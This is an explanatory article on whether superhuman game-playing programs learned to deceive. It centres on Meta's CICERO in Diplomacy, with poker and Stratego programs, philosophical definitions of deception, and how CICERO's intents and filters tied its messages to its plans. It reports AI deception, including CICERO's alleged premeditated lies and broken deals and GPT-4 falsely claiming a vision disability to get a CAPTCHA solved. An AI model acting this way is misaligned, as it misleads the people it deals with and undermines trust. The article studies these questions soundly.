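# Whether superhuman game-playing AIs learned to deceive

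## The games, the machines and the dispute

Computer programs now play many board games, card games and video games better than any person. In some of these games, a player can gain by misleading an opponent. Most of the attention has gone to poker, the negotiation board game Diplomacy, and Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces. The best poker programs bet on weak hands often enough that professionals sometimes fold better ones. In 2022 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, built a program called CICERO to play Diplomacy. CICERO made agreements with human players and did not always keep them. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour is deception and how it arose. Meta's team described CICERO as largely honest, but critics who read its messages found planned lies and broken promises.

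### Three games

Diplomacy is a game for seven players that Allan Calhamer designed and first sold in 1959. Each player commands one of the great powers of Europe in 1901 and starts with three or four armies and fleets. The map has 34 supply centres, and the number a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they can keep. A player who holds 18 centres, more than half, wins. Otherwise the survivors can agree on a draw, and some games stop at a fixed turn and award points by centres held.

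The game has no dice and all units are equally strong, so a lone unit cannot dislodge a defender. An attack succeeds when more units back it than back the defence. A unit can use its turn to support a neighbouring unit's move, even if that unit belongs to another player. Players negotiate mostly about this support.

Each turn of Diplomacy begins with private conversations, two players at a time. Everyone then submits orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. No rule holds players to what they said, and Meta AI writes in an introduction to the game that they can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". Diplomacy players call an attack on an ally a stab. A stab works best against someone who has left a border empty, which people do only next to players they trust.

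In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards go face up on the table over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand and everything bet on it), match the current bet, or raise it by any amount up to their whole stack of chips. If everyone else folds, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards. A weak hand can therefore win through a bluff, which is a bet that could make a better hand fold.

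Stratego is a two-player game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, one of which is a flag. Whoever captures the other's flag wins. The players take turns moving one piece at a time, and each can see where the enemy pieces are but not their ranks. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn both ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. One exception is that the spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures the strongest piece if it attacks first. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count more than 10³³ possible hidden arrangements of pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em.

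### Equilibrium and self-play

Stratego and heads-up (two-player) poker are zero-sum games: whatever one player wins, the other loses. Programs for such games usually aim at an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write u(s, t) for what the first player wins on average when she plays strategy s and her opponent plays t. The pair (s\*, t\*) is an equilibrium when, for every s and t,

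u(s, t\*) ≤ u(s\*, t\*) ≤ u(s\*, t).

The left half means that the first player cannot do better by switching away from s\*, and the right half means that her opponent cannot do better by switching away from t\*. The right half also guarantees that s\* earns at least u(s\*, t\*) whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game, or one where the players alternate sides, that amount is zero, so a player who sticks to s\* cannot lose on average.

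In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Someone who plays Rock half the time and the others a quarter each will lose, on average, a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays Paper. Predictable play is a weakness in poker too, because opponents would soon learn to fold to a player who bet only with the best possible hand. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), call bluffing "a necessary feature" of competitive play but add that bluffing all the time would be a bad strategy.

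Self-play can find such strategies without a teacher. The program starts by acting at random against copies of itself and shifts towards whatever does better. In the version behind the main poker programs, the computer calculates after each simulated hand how much more every other available action would have earned. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and picks actions with high regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has played converges on an equilibrium. Other self-play methods lack that guarantee but can still do very well. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program rewarded only for winning an online strategy game with hidden information. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human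 players 189–67 and 32–18.

Diplomacy is different because it is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The number of supply centres is fixed, but any two players can both gain at a third's expense if they coordinate. An equilibrium strategy then loses its guarantee, since it may rely on the others playing their parts of the same equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which players pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the rest. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly, and players who each choose one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

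A program that has played only with copies of itself has a similar problem with human allies, because it has never had to adapt to their habits. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) that a self-play algorithm reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy without negotiation, but did poorly in games with several humans. In earlier experiments, programs that negotiated with each other ended up using language that people could not interpret. Meta's researchers therefore trained CICERO on records of human games and penalised it during self-play for straying too far from human play. People lie in those games, which makes it harder to explain where CICERO's own conduct came from.

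Six-player poker falls between these cases. The mathematical guarantee does not cover it, but self-play has still produced very strong programs. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this may be because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

### The machines

Libratus plays heads-up no-limit hold'em. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialise in that form of poker. Brown and Sandholm, who built it at Carnegie Mellon University, report that it won by 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). The university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, gave the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of unexpected solutions from AI systems, singles out Libratus's aggressive "overbets", unusually large bets that were not then part of top-level poker.

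Pluribus, which plays against five opponents at once, followed in 2019. It learned its core strategy by playing against copies of itself, without data from human games. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, it faced five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm call that a very high win rate for this form of the game, though the statistical evidence is weaker than it was for Libratus.

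DeepMind's DeepNash also learned by self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that it played 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online site for Stratego. It won 42 and took third place in the site's rankings, which the paper describes as human expert level.

Three years later, Ataraxos, a program built by Sokota and colleagues, achieved the first superhuman result in Stratego. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Niemeijer could study the program's play over three weeks, but it did not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. The team also built a version for Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side that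 calls for more bluffing. That version won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four human players.

CICERO uses a language model to write its messages and a planning program to choose its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in an online Diplomacy league from 19 August to 13 October 2022, without telling opponents in any particular game that one of the players was a machine. It played 40 fast games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An even split among seven players would give each about 14.3%. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

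Finishing second of 19 is a strong result but not a superhuman one, and the team claimed only "human-level" play. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave better evidence of superhuman play in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They counted 20 CICERO wins in 24 games with people and credited the program with "super-human strategy". However, copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 of those games if every seat had an equal chance.

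### The dispute

Meta AI (2022) announced CICERO on 22 November 2022 as a program so good at negotiating that people often preferred working with it to working with other humans. In the scientific paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they had reached human-level play by controlling CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta AI's web page about the games has a section headed "Using honesty as a tactic".

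The team gave its reasons in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit that December. Posting as MetaAI_Official, the team wrote that the best players seldom lie because lying destroys the trust they have built. It added that CICERO might discuss a move and later choose another, but "does not intentionally lie". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, promised in a tweet that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

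Park, Goldstein and colleagues quoted the paper and the tweet in *AI Deception* (2023) and rejected both. After examining transcripts of CICERO's games, they accused it of breaking deals, telling "bald-faced lies" and engaging in "premeditated deception", by which they meant making promises it already planned to break. They wrote that CICERO had turned out to be "an expert liar" despite Meta's efforts. They published the article in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. Peter Park, its first author, made the charge more strongly in a press statement, which Live Science drew on for the headline of *'Master of deception'*.

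The dispute is partly about whether honest play can succeed in Diplomacy. Park told Courthouse News that he found it "very suspicious" that a program could be largely honest and still finish in the top 10%. Meta's team argued that honesty was one of the reasons it did so well. Deciding whether the program deceived players still requires reading its messages.

Refuting the two claims also takes different evidence. One clear case of a planned betrayal would refute "never intentionally backstab". "Largely honest" is a claim about frequency, so a handful of examples, however bad, cannot refute it without a count of how often CICERO kept its word. Lewis's denials and the team's account also both rest on the word "intentionally". Park and colleagues define deception without requiring a program to have beliefs or goals, so some of what they call deception could be compatible with Meta's denials.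 Their charge of premeditation is harder to reconcile with those denials.

Besides the Diplomacy example, they count Pluribus's poker bluffs as learned deception, along with feints by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. They also mistakenly credit Pluribus with the first superhuman result in heads-up poker, which was Libratus's. If a bluff is deception, then every competent poker program deceives, because good play requires bluffing. Many people would hesitate to put a bluff in the same class as a false promise to an ally.

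Three questions follow. What is deception, and does it require an intention? What did CICERO and the other programs do in their messages and moves? Did training to win produce this behaviour, or did it come from another source, such as the human games that CICERO learned from?

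## What counts as deception

A man selling a used car can leave a buyer with a false belief in several ways. He lies if he tells her the car has never been in a crash when he knows it has. He misleads her with true words if he says it passed its inspection in March, even though the brakes failed in May. He withholds information if he never mentions the brakes. He breaks a promise if he agrees to keep the car for her until Saturday and sells it to someone else on Friday. He makes an honest error if he reads her the wrong mileage off an odometer he doesn't know is faulty.

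The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) says that, on the most widely accepted definition, a person lies when they tell someone something they believe to be false and intend the other person to believe it. The statement may still be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving the interrogators about where the man is. People can also deceive without lying or even speaking, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the example of feints in sport.

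Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie as any statement that conflicts with what the speaker believes, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. This partly matches ordinary usage. He describes an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight stories, which varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. People most often called it a lie in the four stories where the speaker thought the statement false. A drawback of Sobel's definition is that it counts most ironic remarks as lies.

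A broken promise need not involve a lie, since a seller who promised to keep a car until Saturday may have meant it when he said so. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that a broken commitment in Diplomacy can be an honest mistake, but that a player who invents a typing error to excuse one is lying. They also count it as deception when a player changes plans without telling an ally, because the ally still relies on the old agreement. This stretches the word, but not absurdly, because a player who knows about that reliance and keeps quiet is letting a false belief stand.

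### Definitions that require an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception, unlike lying, requires success, so a seller who lies to a buyer hasn't deceived her if she doesn't believe him.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much wider definition in their 1977 article *The Intent to Deceive*. As the encyclopedia presents it, a deceiver can cause another person to gain a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief or fail to gain one. The deceiver can also merely allow any of these to happen, which makes eight kinds of deception. Chisholm and Feehan also held that deception can be unintentional, so the seller who misread the mileage would be a deceiver too. Many philosophers disagree and say he only misled the buyer.

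Many also object to counting it as deception when the victim only loses a true belief or fails to gain one. If someone hides a page of the newspaper so that a friend won't read about an earthquake, the friend is kept ignorant but isn't mistaken about anything. If keeping someone ignorant were enough, every card player who conceals a hand would be deceiving the other players.

The traditional definition may also be too narrow. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it is not. Some philosophers hold that he has deceived her, although he did not believe the bridge was dangerous. Their definition requires only that a deceiver not believe the claim himself. This matters for language models, which can make confident claims about subjects on which it is unclear that they hold any view.

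### Signals that mislead

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males they attract. Biologists call this deception, although fireflies presumably have no intentions about what other fireflies believe. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore proposed a definition in 2010 that refers only to signals, probabilities and payoffs. Fallis and Lewis quote it in full in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. Under this definition, a signal carries misinformation if it should lead the receiver to assign a lower probability to the true state of the world or a higher probability to a false one. The signal is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation and benefits from it at the receiver's expense.

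Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but think Skyrms's conditions count too many signals as misleading. If a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing, your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has gone up, so you have been misled under Skyrms's formula, even though you learned only something true. Fallis and Lewis say a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

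Their second correction concerns the benefit to the sender. In one of their games, two states are equally likely. One signal lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/2 to 1/3 and earns the sender 4 points. She would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so Skyrms's formula counts the signal as deceptive. But she could have earned 12 with a signal that gave the receiver no information, so the 4 points do not explain why she would keep sending the misleading one. Fallis and Lewis conclude that it may be an accident. For them, a signal deceives when it misleads the receiver, the sender benefits from that, and the benefit explains why she sends it. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose anything, since people tell white lies for the hearer's own good.

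This improved version has trouble with the fireflies. Once males have adapted to the predators, a flash means that either a mate or a predator is near. A predator's flash is then accurate, since one of the two is near, and it does not make a mate more likely relative to a predator. Fallis and Lewis accepted that such a flash no longer deceives. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this to a business executive's question about whether a lie is still a lie when everyone knows about it. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis have since proposed a new account of what signals mean, under which mimics do mislead. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds a different problem, that functional theories such as Skyrms's also classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

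*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) holds that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, so people can also deceive without intending to.

### A definition for AI systems

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals. The outcome need not be the false belief itself, and can be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. The word "systematic" excludes one-off errors, and for the same reason they don't count a chatbot's ordinary fabrications. As a practical test, they ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human.

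Park and colleagues' definition looks close to the functional one, but it drops an important condition. Fallis and Lewis require that the sender gain from misleading the receiver. Park and colleagues require only that the system regularly cause false beliefs while pursuing some other goal, even if it would do just as well when nobody believed it.

### Deception in formal games

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in a way that a computer can check. Their definition uses causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and players' decisions lead to payoffs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition and applies it to a small war game.

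A commander is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. She knows her strength, but her enemy doesn't. She defends or retreats, and the enemy sees her choice before deciding whether to attack. He wants to attack only if she is weak. She earns 2 points if he doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In the equilibrium considered here, the enemy attacks only if she retreats. A weak commander would earn 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so she defends, as a strong commander does.

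Three tests decide whether a weak commander deceives the enemy:

- **Belief.** A player believes a claim if they act as they would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. The enemy holds back, as he would if he had seen that she was strong, and he would have attacked if he had seen that she was weak. He therefore believes, falsely, that she is strong.
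- **Intention.** A player intends an outcome if they would have been content with another policy had that outcome been guaranteed. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak commander would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2. So she defends in order to prevent the attack.
- **Deception.** A player deceives another about a claim if they intentionally cause the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and they do not believe it themselves. The weak commander meets all three conditions.

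The enemy in this example may know that weak commanders also defend, and he may correctly put the chance that this commander is strong at 90%. Under the definition, he still has a false belief one time in ten. Fallis and Lewis would disagree, because a signal the sender gives in every state carries no information and so cannot mislead.

Sobel sides with Ward's group here, because he compares a message with what the sender could have sent instead. Write μ(·|m) for the receiver's probabilities after message m. The message is deceptive in state θ if there is some other message n, which leaves θ possible, such that

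μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of probabilities that rules θ out. In other words, the receiver's beliefs after m are a blend of what he would have believed after n and something certainly wrong. Suppose that retreating would have convinced the enemy that the commander was weak. His beliefs after seeing her defend, 10% weak and 90% strong, are then one part that conviction to nine parts of its opposite. Defending is therefore deceptive when she is weak.

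Sobel's comparison makes the definition broad. A sender who could have told the whole truth can deceive by telling only part of it, even if the receiver ends up better informed than before. But lies that everyone expects need not deceive. An employer who knows that references exaggerate can discount them and judge the candidate correctly. Sobel also distinguishes deception from damage, meaning a worse result for the receiver. The choice between his baseline and Fallis and Lewis's will matter for poker, where good players know how often their opponents bluff.

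### Four hard cases

A moth that looks like bark, a broken thermometer, a chatbot that repeats a common myth and a trap in chess can each leave someone with a false belief. Which of these count as deception depends on the definition and, for the chess trap, on who sets it.

| Case | Intentional | Functional | Park and colleagues | Causal games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged moth | No | Usually | Yes | No |
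| Broken thermometer | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot repeating a myth | Not without a contrary belief | No | Yes | No |
| Chess trap set by a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same trap from a chess engine | No | No | Yes | No |

The moth has no intention, so the traditional definition excludes it. The causal-game definition excludes it too, because an agent under that definition must be something that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, and a moth cannot change its wings. Anyone who thinks that camouflage deceives will find both definitions too narrow. The functional definition includes the moth because birds ate its more visible relatives. Even so, if every moth in a wood were perfectly camouflaged, a bird could learn nothing from seeing bark about whether a moth was there, so it would be ignorant rather than misled.

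No one wants to call a faulty thermometer a deceiver, because it chooses nothing and gains nothing from its reading, although it fits the dictionary definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from, "to cause to believe what is false". A hotel might leave a thermometer stuck at 21 degrees because guests then complain less about the cold. The reading would then persist because it misleads guests, but the hotel would be the deceiver.

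Chatbots learn from human writing, and some repeat the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. Park and colleagues list this as deception by imitation because the false belief is systematic and training rewarded the program for matching text, not for accuracy. This category seems too broad. Training would have rewarded the sentence just as much if no reader had believed it, and a student who copies an encyclopedia's error in good faith is not deceiving anyone. Park and colleagues also cite evidence that some language models give more wrong answers to users who appear less educated. This pattern is stranger and worse, but it does not show that the models gain anything by misleading those users.

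In chess, both players see the whole board. A trap is a move that invites a natural but losing reply, such as taking an unprotected pawn. A person who sets one usually hopes the opponent will think the pawn is free, which is deception on the traditional definition. A conventional chess engine picks the move that does best against the strongest reply it can find. If it leaves a pawn unprotected, it has calculated that the move is good even against an opponent who sees everything, so its choice does not depend on the opponent making a mistake. Park and colleagues' definition would still count an engine that regularly wins this way as deceptive. Sobel proves that deception cannot occur in equilibrium when the receiver knows everything the sender knows, which fits the engine better than the person. Real players miss things in plain view, so his theorem does not show that a human trap is honest.

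### Whether a machine can intend to mislead

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone, so research on deceptive AI has to attribute beliefs to it. The paper adds that attributing beliefs is harder with language models than with people or animals. Changing a few words in the prompt can alter what a model seems to believe, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

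Park and colleagues reply that such debates "provide little comfort" if AI systems are spreading false beliefs. A person who loses money because of a chatbot's false story has lost it regardless of what happened inside the program, which gives people writing safety rules a good reason to look at behaviour first. Tarsney (2024) goes further in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* and argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people ordinarily apply to each other.

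Park and colleagues also think that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They draw on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role rather than by what it is made of. On one version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In one of their examples, the language model GPT-4 told a human worker during a test that it had a vision disability, so that he would solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it. They say the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 had the goal of tricking him. Other functionalists also require internal representations of the right kind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have both such representations and dispositions to act.

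Some critics say that a language model only plays characters and does not believe what they say. Park and colleagues think this changes little, since a model can learn to play deceptive characters. But it does limit what an experiment can establish, because a model playing a liar and a model with its own reasons to lie may write the same message. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, complain that researchers use several role-play theories inconsistently, and that it is unclear what each predicts.

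The more damaging objection to a behavioural definition is that it counts too much as deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades shares on inside information, and the second whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it. This looks like a cover-up, but the coins are independent and nothing in the machine favours hiding a trade over admitting one. Loading the coins to make this outcome more frequent would not make it any more deliberate. Shkolnikov allows that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks, but calls it too coarse to explain why a system did something.

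He suggests comparing two false statements, which could tell the difference. A system that has made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, while a system that has not traded gains nothing by confessing. If the system favours the false denial but not the false confession, the advantage of misleading someone is probably affecting its choice. Even then, it might have picked up the strategy from its training data or instructions rather than devised it.

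Shkolnikov also warns against trusting a model's later account of its plans. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of a secret number. If asking for the number in identical copies of the conversation produces different answers, the model cannot have settled on one beforehand. The explanation a program gives after breaking an agreement is weak evidence of what it was planning when it agreed.

Most programs in this dispute are easier to examine than a chatbot. Researchers can compare a poker program's bets with the cards it stores, and CICERO's messages with the moves its planner computed, without first deciding whether a computer has beliefs in the human sense.

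### What to ask about each game

The definitions disagree about three facts, and the evidence for each comes from a different place.

1. *Did the message or move cause or sustain a false belief?* The evidence is what the other player did and said, and what they would have thought otherwise. A lie that nobody believes fails this test.
2. *Did the system represent the truth?* For a program this means checking whether it held the relevant information, such as its cards or its planned moves, when it acted. A system that has the truth stored but never uses it in choosing a message meets this condition only in a thin sense.
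3. *Did the system choose the message because it would mislead?* The best evidence is a comparison with what it would have done if the other player could not be misled, or if misleading them brought no advantage.

When a chess engine's opponent blunders into a trap, the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the third is no. When a chatbot repeats a myth, the answer to the first is yes if the user believes it, the answer to the second is uncertain, and the answer to the third is no, as far as anyone has shown.

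"Because" in the third question can refer to a calculation the program makes during the game or to the training that shaped it. A program might learn a misleading habit because the habit helped it win games, and later repeat it without working out its effect on anyone. Fallis and Lewis could call that deception, since the benefit of misleading people explains the habit, but the traditional definition also requires the program to intend the false belief.

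## How CICERO was made to say what it planned

Separate programs choose CICERO's moves and write its messages, so the easiest way to make it lie would be to give the writing program a false plan. Meta's team abandoned deliberate deception during development and gave the writing program the moves CICERO currently planned to play. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and helps it coordinate with allies, but that CICERO's messages can also reveal to an enemy where it will attack next.

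### From plan to message

During each negotiation period, CICERO repeats five steps:

1. A model of human play reads the board and the conversations and predicts what each player will do.
2. A planner shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit each player. It then picks a single action for CICERO, which consists of one order for each of its units.
3. CICERO picks an action for the player it is about to write to. The two actions together form the intent.
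4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) writes candidate messages from the intent, the board and the conversation so far.
5. Several filters reject bad candidates, and CICERO sends one that passes.

CICERO then plans again, because any message it sends or receives may change what the players will do. When the turn ends, it carries out its latest plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which a single reply changes CICERO's plan. CICERO, playing France, is at war with England and has just offered to end the fighting. If England agrees to pull its fleet out of the English Channel, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will do so, withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, keeps its armies where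 they are and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.

The planner weighs how good an action is against how likely a person would be to play it after the same conversation. When it predicts another player's moves, it gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would play the action, according to the model in step 1, and Q(a) is the score the player can expect from it. The number λ balances the two. A large λ keeps the prediction close to ordinary human play, while a small λ shifts it toward the action with the highest expected score. CICERO treats the type of player it is facing as unknown, so it uses a range of values for λ.

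For its own move, CICERO picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log τ(a),

and sets λ at only 0.003. Suppose it has been discussing a withdrawal, and the model of human play makes withdrawing nine times as likely as attacking. Withdrawing then gets a bonus of 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007, relative to attacking. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average player gets about 0.143. If the attack would raise CICERO's expected score by 0.01, it attacks. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, say that the small λ makes CICERO prefer consistency with its dialogue when several actions have similar values. Its earlier words therefore work roughly as a tie-breaker.

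The team made the planner choose a single action for CICERO, although it produces a mixture of possible actions for the other players. With a mixture, CICERO might have described one action in its message and played another.

The partner's half of the intent is a proposal. CICERO considers only actions that the partner seems reasonably likely to play and that people would plausibly talk about in that situation, then picks the one that is best for itself. If the intent has CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the partner's support, the language model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

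### What happened to the human lies

The language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people sent in 40,408 online games. To learn to write from a plan, it needed a plan paired with each message, but the records contained no plans, only the orders that each player submitted at the end of the turn.

If the team had used those orders as the plans, CICERO could have learned to lie by imitating people. Suppose France holds Belgium, and the human playing England writes "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacks it. A language model trained on that message and order would learn to promise not to attack Belgium when the plan is to attack it. Later, when CICERO's planner chose to attack Belgium, the model might write the same promise, even though the planner had supplied the true plan.

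Meta's researchers instead trained a separate model to label each message with the moves it described. The model was given the conversation only up to that message, so a later change of plan could not affect the label. The researchers also added two invented messages at the end, one from each player, saying "I've entered those orders." The model then predicted the players' moves as if they had reached an agreement and would keep it.

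For England's message, the model that predicts moves should predict ones that don't attack Belgium. England's lie stays in the training data, but it is now paired with a plan that matches it. The language model then learns to write "I won't attack Belgium" when the plan is not to attack Belgium.

This works only if the labelling model takes people at their word. If it had learned from every game, it would have seen many promises followed by attacks. The team therefore tried to remove the turns in which people lied about their orders. It had no list of lies, but people often complain after one, so it estimated how likely a complaint would be at the start of the next turn. Brown and colleagues give the formula for this "lie score":

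L(sₜ, Dₜ) = max over i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ), summed over every m in M.

In this formula, sₜ is the state of the game in turn *t*, Dₜ is that turn's dialogue, and M is a set of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". The probabilities came from an earlier dialogue model that had not learned to use intents. For each pair of players, the formula adds up the chances of all the complaints, and the score is the highest total. Suppose France has a 0.003 chance of sending England one complaint and a 0.001 chance of sending another. The total for that pair is 0.004, which is the score if no other pair has a higher total.

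The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. That figure was a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lie. The score also measures lying only indirectly, so a lie that nobody would resent gets a low score, and a player who entered the wrong orders by mistake might get a high one.

The team tested the labels on 194 messages that it had marked by hand with the orders each one described. The basic labelling model included the right orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, and adding the invented agreement messages raised it to 93%. Removing the suspected lies raised it to 97%, or about eight more messages.

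The team trained the labelling model, which CICERO does not use during play, on a truthful subset of the dataset. They trained the language model on the full set of messages, apart from about 20,000 held back for validation. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, told Vice for *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the language model had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data". Later accounts have confused the two models. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained CICERO "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset", and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and says that the team excluded deceptive training data.

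Relabelling leaves few examples of someone planning an attack and discussing it with the victim. People seldom announce attacks, and when they lie about one, the label shows a peaceful plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile intents were sometimes unlike anything in the language model's training data. CICERO's messages are therefore likely to match its plans least reliably when it is about to attack the person it is writing to, which is also when a false message would do the most harm.

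### How well the messages matched the plans

Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect of intents before any filtering. Two expert players, both members of the team, chose 126 interesting situations from human games and judged the messages that three models wrote for those situations, without knowing which model wrote which. They found 92.86% of the messages from CICERO's language model consistent with its plan, compared with 83.33% for a version that saw the board but no intent and 76.19% for one that saw only the conversation.

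Intents clearly helped, but much of the agreement did not depend on them. Many Diplomacy messages are vague enough to fit almost any plan, so a model that was not given the plan still seldom contradicted it. The remaining nine messages are also a lot for a program that sent 5,277 in its 40 league games, so the team added filters.

In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, calls what CICERO says over a game "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". The expert ratings are evidence against this for single messages at the moment CICERO writes them. But they don't cover a whole game, in which CICERO may replace the plan behind a message several times before anyone moves.

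One filter checks whether a message contradicts CICERO's plan. It uses a model that predicts moves from dialogue to calculate the probability of CICERO's planned action with and without the message. If CICERO plans to attack Belgium, for example, "I won't attack Belgium" should lower the probability of that attack. The filter rejects any message that lowers the probability by more than 0.005.

To set this threshold, the team used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO had played against people. Annotators found that 20 contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of those (65%) and also removed 24% of the other messages. In the league games, it rejected 18.78% of the messages it checked.

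On these figures, filtering would reduce the share of contradictory messages from about 2% to a little under 1%. If that rate had held in the league games, CICERO would have sent roughly one contradictory message per game. The estimate is rough because it is based on 20 examples from an early version, and the team used the same examples to choose the threshold.

The filter also checks only CICERO's own action in the current turn, so a message can misdescribe next year's plans or a deal with a third player and still pass.

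A separate group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense, including messages that contradict earlier ones. In a test on 362 messages, it caught 83% of the nonsense. Meta AI published an example of such a contradiction. CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy whether it could move an army to Venice, then said it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". The Italian player replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" This looks more like a mistake than a trick, since CICERO gained nothing from it.

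### Choosing messages for their value

An honest description of an attack helps the victim defend against it, so the team added another filter that estimates how each message would affect CICERO's chances in the game.

The language model writes eight candidate messages. For each one, the planner predicts what the recipient would do after reading it and calculates how well CICERO's planned action would then score. The calculation assumes that the recipient does not know which action CICERO has chosen. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter discards the worst three. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. CICERO then chooses at random among the remaining messages, so it does not always send the highest-scoring one.

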